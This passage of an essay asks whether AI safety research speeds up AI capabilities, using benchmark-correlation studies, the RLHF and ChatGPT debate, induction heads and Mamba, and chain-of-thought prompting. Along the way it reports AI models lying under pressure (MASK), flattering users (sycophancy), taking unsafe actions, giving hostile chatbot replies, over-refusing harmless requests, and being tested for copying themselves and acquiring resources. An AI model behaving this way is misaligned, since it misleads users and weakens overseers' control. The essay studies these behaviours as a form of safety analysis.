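But the test only detects changes in the scores a team records. InstructGPT's scores on some academic exams fell at first, so it would have passed a test based on those exams, even though customers found it much more useful. The test also can't show what other researchers will later build on an idea, which was MIRI's main worry, and it doesn't apply to a theory nobody has yet used to change a model.

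### The *Safetywashing* study

The test also needs a safety measure that does more than track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many popular measures fail this requirement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study.

The team first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected results from 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.

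Next, Ren and colleagues compared how the same models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

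| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
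| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured general capability. More capable models usually knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The team suggested that tests of knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour do, but warned against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

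Small differences in a benchmark's design can greatly change how its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has some questions that can be answered from the supplied text and others that can't. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for the answerable questions and −0.37 for the unanswerable ones. BBQ includes the answerable questions only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

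### Why a correlation does not measure acceleration

These correlations come from comparing finished models. A larger model trained on more text will usually score higher on exams and on TruthfulQA, which produces a correlation even if no safety paper has contributed to either score.

A high correlation therefore suggests that ordinary progress will improve the safety score anyway. In the expected-value model, this lowers the benefit of a paper that improves the same score, but the correlation doesn't show whether the paper brings more capable AI closer. A low correlation doesn't rule out acceleration either. For example, a new way to resist jailbreaks might also make training cheaper, which the correlations wouldn't show.

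Ren and colleagues describe a measure that works in one setting and misleads in another. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on the model's accuracy. It can be useful for comparing two calibration methods on a single model. Across language models, though, its correlation with accuracy is about 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves accuracy out.

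This is a reason to run the before-and-after test on one model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build that control into the benchmark.

They also advise safety researchers to skip problems that larger models will solve and work on those that will remain. Whether this is good advice depends on how soon those models arrive. If a safety method fixes a dangerous flaw a year before larger models would have, people are safer for that year.

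### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Several of the same researchers then built a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task with a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions to find out what it believed. They counted a lie if its answer to the task contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a developer can't expect to improve the honesty score just by training a bigger model. The team improved honesty somewhat with simple interventions, one of which changed the model's internal activity.

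*PropensityBench* (2025) also found only a weak link between general capability and how prone models were to unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most prone to such actions. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less prone to them. *PropensityBench* measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The 2024 study tested the same leaderboard, under an earlier name, as a benchmark for alignment.

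Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of the 2024 findings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 safety and capability benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. The result held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

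Desai and colleagues use BBQ to show how this happens. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, but it was more strongly linked to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

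Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability alone explained neither tendency. A team that improves refusal should therefore check for excessive caution as well as capability gains.

Some of the patterns came from how researchers marked the tests. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A correlation with capability may therefore partly reflect a test's format.

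The choice of models and measures matters too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested nine models, which would have supported the opposite conclusion, but it fell once they had tested 20.

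R-Judge's main score is also easy to inflate. A program that labels every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. A safety score can therefore rise without any improvement in safety or capability.

Even a well-designed before-and-after test is limited by the existing benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The test therefore favours problems that people have already noticed, which are the ones that worry Wei Dai.

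### Solving problems that leaders already recognise

In November 2025, Dai divided safety problems into "legible" and "illegible" ones. Company leaders and policymakers understand a legible problem, and Dai assumes they are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so they may go ahead without a solution. He accepts that real problems lie on a scale between the two.

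His argument has three steps:

- Solving a recognised problem removes a reason to wait, so very powerful AI arrives sooner.
- Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that leaders don't recognise.
- Work on recognised problems may therefore do little good, or even cause harm overall.

Dai would rather researchers brought unrecognised problems to leaders' attention. He thinks this is almost as good as solving the problems, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Funders and other researchers probably overlook the same problems, he argues, so an extra person can contribute more. He thinks researchers should consider moving on once a problem becomes widely recognised.

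The effect of extra safety research depends heavily on the developer, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a system will be ready in 12 months, and researchers will take 24 months to solve a recognised problem and 22 to solve an unrecognised one. A developer that waits for the recognised problem to be solved deploys the system after 24 months, when researchers have solved both. If extra research solves the recognised problem in 15 months, the developer deploys the system then, and the unrecognised problem remains unsolved for the first seven months of deployment.

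A developer that doesn't wait deploys the system after 12 months with or without the extra research. The research then causes no acceleration, and it cuts users' exposure to the recognised problem from 12 months to three.

If both problems do equal harm for each month they go unsolved, the extra research does more good than harm as long as the chance that the developer waits is below about 56%. If the unrecognised problem is five times as harmful, the limit falls to about 20%. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if developers are fairly likely to wait or the unrecognised problem is much worse than the recognised one.

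Some readers thought recognised problems rarely delay anyone. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone clearly showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's training delay in 2026 give Dai's assumption more support than it had when he wrote. But the length of such a delay also limits the harm he describes. If a developer would have waited six weeks for a solution, giving it one immediately can bring its next system forward by six weeks at most.

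Dai also considered the objection, based on Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that some obscure problems may be impossible to solve until researchers have dealt with more obvious ones. For example, aligning today's models may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai replied that he would question how strong this connection is and ask whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

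A commenter worried instead that solutions to recognised problems often make the unrecognised ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. If that is right, work on recognised problems can do harm even when developers don't wait.

Dai's advice can also discourage useful work on protection. One reader said the argument had made them care slightly less about protecting people from chemical, biological and nuclear threats involving AI. Those threats are well recognised, but safeguards against them can save lives even if developers deploy their systems a little sooner as a result.

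Many readers asked Dai for examples of unrecognised problems, and he later published a list of those he had tried to draw attention to, some of which had since become better known. His approach makes results hard to judge, because a researcher has to persuade people that a problem matters before they can value any progress on it.

It also doesn't mean that researchers must avoid AI companies. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, and he had the idea while trying to understand why. A reader replied that someone who understands an obscure problem could join Anthropic to explain it to the staff there.

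### Useful methods and costly safeguards

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader claim than Dai's. He writes that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning they bring powerful AI closer. Companies want AI systems that do what people ask, so they quickly use alignment methods to improve their products and their engineers' tools. An obedient system can help write the code for a more dangerous one, and interpretability can help developers improve their systems.

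Critch doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad. He was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. He also thinks powerful AI can sometimes be safer if it arrives earlier, because by a later date developers may have built up so much computing equipment that the AI's abilities jump suddenly. He thinks no technical field is safe in every setting, so he asks researchers to consider who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them.

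Critch bases his claim on long observation of the field and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He would be right that acceleration is common even if almost every advance sped up AI by only a few hours, but acceleration that small would rarely decide whether a project is worth doing. Christiano's estimate that safety research speeds up progress by less than 1% is compatible with Critch's claim.

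A forum writer argues that safety research without regulation could leave the least careful company in front. Careful companies would lose time adopting new safety tests, while reckless companies would ignore them and move ahead. The reckless companies would then extend their lead because they would attract more investment and have better models to help with their research.

If extra tests slow a careful company's progress by 10%, it will be three to four months behind after three years. The gap would be wider if AI systems did much of the research. But the writer says the claim that caution slows companies is perhaps the weakest premise, and concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

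Which of these arguments applies depends largely on how much a safeguard burdens the company using it. A method that makes a product better will spread to careful and reckless companies alike, and may speed up both, as Critch expects. A test that takes three months and brings in no customers may spread only to the careful ones. Research that cuts the same test to three days would help a careful company keep up, so the argument about uneven adoption is a reason to make safeguards easier to adopt as well as to regulate. The forum writer argues only for regulation, and asks donors to spend more on policy and advocacy.

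### Recognising accelerating research in advance

All this advice requires researchers to predict what their work will do. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks they usually can't, and that sorting research into "alignment" and "capabilities" by its effects is a mistake.

Important discoveries are often useful well beyond the problems that led to them. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all living things. Ngo expects major discoveries about neural networks to have similarly wide uses.

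He also gives examples from safety research. Methods for supervising advanced AI can help people catch mistakes and bad behaviour, but they can also produce better training data. In one case, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Methods for extracting a model's unstated knowledge could expose deception, and might also let scientists use knowledge about proteins that is now hidden inside AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting their shapes.

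Researchers disagree about which effects are good, so even perfect predictions wouldn't settle which research to choose. Christiano has defended work on RLHF and on AI agents built from language models. Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is much harder than Christiano does, regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful.

Ngo adds that most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for general AI. Like Conjecture's point that few researchers work at the cutting edge, this weakens the argument from proportion.

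He proposes judging research by its approach instead. He favours work that deals with a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance, and that explains how a model thinks rather than only how it behaves. By these standards, the clearest example of capabilities research is making models larger, and the clearest example of alignment research is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose.

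A researcher can apply these standards before starting a project, but they don't predict whether the work will speed up AI. Agent foundations, for example, is the kind of theory that MIRI kept secret because it might do so.

How much a project depends on advanced models is no better a warning sign. A forum author used a language model to rate 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. About 64% needed either no AI model or only models behind the frontier for their main result, and less than 3% needed a frontier model. Researchers can therefore do a lot of safety work without the most advanced systems. But that 64% included all 43 items on theory, and a theory developed without a frontier model could still help someone build a better model later.

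Ren and colleagues share Ngo's distrust of prediction by argument, but want researchers to rely on measurement. A team developing a training method can run the before-and-after test on a small model and drop the project if capabilities rise sharply. This test is a much better guide than intuition, though the team will already have learned the method by then.

### Drawing the line in policy

Governments that want to slow some kinds of AI research face the same difficulty. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This definition depends on the work's effects, so it covers work on a safety method that also makes models more capable.

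The think tank IFP proposes a narrower approach. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each after careful analysis. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would steer their computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards making further automation of AI research safer, for example by improving the safety of the models themselves.

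Some projects would fall on both sides of this line. A company could call a system safety work because it catches mistakes in AI-written answers, then use the corrected answers to train a stronger model. Regulators would have to look at how the company used the system as well as its stated purpose.

Dai's argument raises a further problem for this plan. If a company must stop risky research until it has made automation safer, it can resume once it has solved the safety problems that regulators recognise. Whether that is desirable depends on how many serious problems the regulators have missed.

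A proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence relies partly on the computing power used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. But it would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, so officials would still have to judge what a piece of research might lead to.

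## How much has safety research sped up AI so far?

Officials and researchers trying to predict a finding's effects can at least look at what earlier findings led to. People who argue about accidental acceleration usually cite the same few cases: RLHF, the interpretability research behind some newer network designs, a published safety test of GPT-4, and a prompt that makes models reason step by step. In each case, it matters who used the finding, what would have happened without it, and whether secrecy would have changed the outcome.

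### RLHF before ChatGPT

RLHF for large neural networks began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a team from OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't write as a formula, such as cleaning a table well. They linked this to the worry that AI systems may pursue objectives that differ from what people want.

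People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, as one later did for InstructGPT. If the model gives one clip a total score of a and the other a total score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). A clip that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time. People judged less than 1% of the AI system's behaviour, and the system learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

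The basic idea was older than the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They cite work on learning from human ratings that goes back to 2011, and say their method follows the same approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with small problems, and the 2017 team made the approach work with deep networks on much harder ones. Somebody else would probably have done this eventually, but it might have taken a while. Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human feedback was too expensive to be practical.

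The move to language models took longer than Christiano had planned. A first attempt in mid-2017 gave poor results. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues then applied it to what became InstructGPT. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a similar method to train a model for conversation.

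Christiano defended this work in early 2023. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the simple solutions and seen how they fail. Several more ambitious proposals also use the same components, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

He thought the harm was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that faster growth later would partly make up for a slower start.

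In a footnote he estimated his own contribution, calling the numbers a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

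The objection Christiano found most convincing concerns the benefit of developing RLHF early. He had wanted it early so that researchers could move on to methods such as debate, but most of that follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. His estimate of how large the models needed to be was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. In the expected-value model, this lowers the benefit, B, so even a few days of acceleration are harder to justify.

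### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. ChatGPT had just become hugely popular, and Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that to RLHF.

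Habryka also doubted that other companies would soon have done the same. He wrote that no other capabilities laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used human feedback to train a research chatbot, Sparrow, by September 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI and worked on it. These examples show that the method spread easily with the people who knew it, but they provide little evidence of how soon researchers without that connection would have developed it.

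Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, whereas earlier models were aimed at software developers, and anyone could try it for free on a simple web page. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and he expected them to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

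The participants had some evidence on this point, because OpenAI had released two closely related models a few months apart. It had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that such comparisons did not isolate the effect of RLHF. They would understate its importance because text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and so already made some use of human feedback. They would overstate it if text-davinci-003 also had other improvements, such as better training data.

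One user had found test conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but noticed a clear improvement on the day ChatGPT came out. This fits Habryka's account, but it also fits Christiano's, because OpenAI had not trained the older model for conversation.

Habryka found further support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone, and called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, using RLHF as well as imitation could turn a chatbot that a company couldn't sell into one that it could. But he was guessing about Microsoft's methods from outside the company. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way it did.

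### From billions of dollars to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things. Habryka meant all spending on AI, including spending inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year and that successful products explained about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that to be worth $10 billion, which seemed right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

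Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of total spending, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

Habryka's own estimate was eight to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and might speed it up three to five times as much as average AI spending. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. The two estimates therefore differed by a factor of four to eight, though the disagreement had at first looked fundamental.

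Another commenter thought Habryka's estimate of total spending was far too high and suggested around $50 billion for the major companies. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase. At Christiano's rate of roughly half a week for each percentage point, that would be a speedup of eight to ten weeks. But Habryka had checked his $10 billion figure by treating it as a share of the total, so a smaller total would also be a reason to lower that figure.

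These figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more. Halving the estimates gives half a week to two weeks for Christiano and four to eight weeks for Habryka. Both are longer than the few days in Christiano's footnote, but the footnote covers one person's work, while the ChatGPT estimates cover everyone's.

Weeks may also be a poor measure of some of the harm. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the field, including large ones he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and that this would make regulation harder. A commenter thought regulation could become easier instead, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and startling products make the public more willing to support it.

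Secrecy would probably have changed this history only a little, since OpenAI could have released ChatGPT without publishing its method. Rivals would still have seen what a good chatbot could do, and they could have imitated it or hired people who knew the method. Christiano's colleagues moved to DeepMind and Anthropic while OpenAI was publishing freely, and they would have taken their knowledge with them under secrecy too. Secrecy would have most affected companies with no former OpenAI staff. Not developing RLHF at all would have had a larger effect, although by Christiano's account it would mostly have left the work for others to do later.

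### Reinforcement learning after ChatGPT

Since 2024, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reward answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests, rather than answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. Reinforcement learning is now a routine stage of training. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, lists it as one of the steps that follow pre-training.

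Christiano and Habryka made their estimates before this happened, so neither figure includes it. Whether RLHF deserves some of the credit is debatable. The new part of the 2017 method was a model of human preferences, and training on checkable answers doesn't need one. Christiano and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning had already succeeded on large problems where the reward was easy to specify, such as Atari games and Go. A company that wanted a language model to do better at mathematics could have started from that work.

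However, the RLHF projects may have sped up reasoning models by getting reinforcement learning to run on large language models. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project required a lot of new software for this, and by 2024 OpenAI had years of practice with it. ChatGPT's income also helped pay for later work. If the RLHF projects brought reasoning models forward by even a month, that effect might be larger than anything Christiano counted in his footnote.

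Christiano gave one reason to doubt this, which was that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have applied reinforcement learning to language models even if the safety team had never existed. Christiano was confident of this because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would help companies sell AI. They did not settle the point. It matters more now than it did in 2023 because imitation, which may have been a fair substitute for RLHF in a chatbot, is a weaker substitute for training that lets a model find solutions nobody has shown it.

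### Induction heads and the cost of long inputs

The clearest example from interpretability starts with the induction head, a pattern that researchers found inside transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers compare each token with earlier ones, and each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in different ways. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head finds what followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

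A team at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads also play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Researchers still take the idea seriously. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues described induction heads as particularly important for this ability and worked out how training produces them in a small network.

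Attention is powerful, but it compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. A text twice as long takes about four times as much. State space models, an alternative design, avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In principle they needed less computation on long inputs, but they were worse at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper by Fu, Dao and colleagues, used the Anthropic team's work to find out why. It tested small networks on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the network must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must then give the number paired with one of the letters. Attention scored 100% on both tasks. Two existing state space models scored 7% and 36% on the induction-head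 task, where guessing gives 5%, and 78% and 86% on associative recall, where guessing gives 25%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering particular tokens and at comparing tokens. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the last few tokens, and another can keep a piece of information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by signals from the current token, which lets it compare tokens. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

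H3 also came close to transformers on real text. Perplexity, the usual measure, is lower when a model predicts text better. A transformer with about 125 million parameters scored 20.6 and an H3 model of the same size scored 21.0, while the older designs scored 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid with H3 layers and two attention layers did best, at 19.6.

With H3, the work grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the length of the input. If the input becomes 32 times as long, growing from 2,048 tokens to 65,536, the comparisons in an attention layer increase about 1,000-fold, while N log N increases about 47-fold.

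In early 2023, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues introduced Hyena in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They extended H3's design and used a larger set of tests, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to choose the new one. Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, its layers ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. But the team had tested it only on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.

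Commentators therefore expected little from either design. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treated H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. However, it predicted that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because designs of this type seemed unlikely to become the best available. One commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability for other advances before, but that, as far as the commenter knew, none of these had contributed to leading models. Clever designs that help small networks often stop helping in much larger ones.

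### What became of these designs

H3 and Hyena did not catch on, but a successor, Mamba, did. Tri Dao, who had worked on both, and Albert Gu introduced it in December 2023. *Mamba* (2023) describes a network that merges H3's design with another standard part of the transformer. What the network keeps in its running summary also depends on the content of the text. Gu and Dao based this change on intuitions from two artificial tasks, including the induction-head task. H3 and Hyena did poorly in Gu and Dao's tests. Mamba solved the induction-head task for sequences of more than a million tokens, and a version with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

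Later versions of Mamba are now used in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that mostly use Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with only a few attention layers. As a model generates text, an attention layer uses a record of the text that grows with every token, whereas a Mamba-2 layer stores a fixed amount. By NVIDIA's own measurement, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* produces text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy, though several other design features contribute to the speed. NVIDIA kept the combination of Mamba-2 and attention in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

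A second line of work led closer to the frontier. According to *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), researchers combined Mamba-2 with DeltaNet to make Gated DeltaNet. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then developed Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a more fine-grained version of Gated DeltaNet that can forget some kinds of information faster than others. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the model scored just below GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

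Other developers have made similar choices. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01 and Qwen3.5 among the models that use such layers. In Qwen3.5, three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each full attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that recent frontier models with these cheaper layers still combine them with attention, using either a few full attention layers or attention that covers only the most recent text.

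The doubts of 2023 therefore now look wrong in one respect, because a design documented as drawing on interpretability research is used in models near the frontier and still works after a great deal of scaling. It is much less clear how much of this would have happened without the work on induction heads. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) had already tested forms of attention that need less compute on recalling values from key-value pairs, and had proposed the update rule on which DeltaNet is based. Fu and colleagues also credit the associative-recall task to earlier work. Kimi Delta Attention thus builds partly on research that drew on induction heads and partly on research that did not.

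Interpretability mostly contributed a good test, the induction-head task. The older state space models failed it almost completely, though they did fairly well on associative recall, a test researchers already had. This made their weakness easier to see and may have saved Fu's team some months. Even if it brought H3 forward by a year, it did not necessarily bring Kimi K3 forward by as much, because many other people were trying to make attention more efficient.

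If the Anthropic team had kept its paper private, the designers of H3 and Mamba would have lost this test and some of their inspiration. Interpretability researchers would also have lost one of their field's best-known results, which people were still building on three years later. The team could hardly have foreseen this use, because its paper explains how existing transformers learn from examples and gives no obvious guidance on how to replace them.

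There is little evidence that interpretability has helped to train the leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding about one model's internals changed how a company trained its next one. Outsiders can trace the link from induction heads to Mamba because academics wrote about it.

### A safety test and AutoGPT

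When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. In one test, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, checked whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. (The team is now a separate organisation called METR.) The testers put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself.

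About two weeks later, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that gives GPT-4 a goal and lets it plan and carry out the steps in a loop. It was hugely popular for a while. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that its developer had got the idea from the system card, and that a safety evaluation had therefore accidentally helped start the fashion for AI agents. The commenter thought this had probably sped things up by no more than a few weeks, because many people were already building similar things, such as LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to tools.

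The commenter gave the claim from memory and offered no evidence about what AutoGPT's developers had read. The commenter also didn't specify what arrived a few weeks sooner. If it was AutoGPT, the effect on powerful AI was probably much smaller, because AutoGPT often got stuck and later agents improved mainly because the models did. The short interval between GPT-4 and AutoGPT supports the commenter's main point, because others would soon have tried an idea that a developer could turn into a working program within two weeks.

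OpenAI could have avoided this effect with fairly little loss by publishing the result, that GPT-4 failed the test, and keeping the description of the loop secret. But readers would have found it harder to judge whether the testers had tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities, and a weak test would make the result meaningless. Much of the idea would also have got out anyway, because anyone who learns that experts have tested whether a model can act on its own will think of letting it try.

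The commenter mentioned the case only as an example of a downside that the benefits outweighed, including clear evidence of danger that might persuade regulators. Soares, whose request to stop advancing capabilities had started the discussion, did not dispute this. He said his request was for people who push the frontier on purpose, not for alignment researchers whose work sometimes does so as a side effect.

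### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google reported that large language models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt includes the sentence "Let's think step by step". Other researchers at Google had shown a few months earlier that worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Conjecture has argued that players of AI Dungeon knew the trick years before and that their silence slowed AI down.

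The technique led towards reasoning models, because developers later trained models to write out their reasoning. This particular prompt may not have been necessary, since at least three groups found some version of the technique independently, and people who use language models every day were bound to ask one to show its working.

This also makes it a poor example of secrecy. Anyone with access to a capable model could discover the technique by typing a sentence, so a group could keep it secret only if millions of other users didn't try it. Such a secret could last a few years only while few people had access to these models.

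This work is hard to count as safety research, because the players wanted better stories, the academics wanted better scores on reasoning tests, and neither group was trying to prevent catastrophic failures. Alignment researchers did take an interest, since written reasoning gives people something to check, but their interest doesn't change who found the technique or why. The case shows that an idea that takes little effort to try can have a large effect on capabilities, but it shouldn't count as accidental acceleration by safety researchers.

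### The estimates and their quality

| Finding or event | Estimated effect | Who estimated it | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
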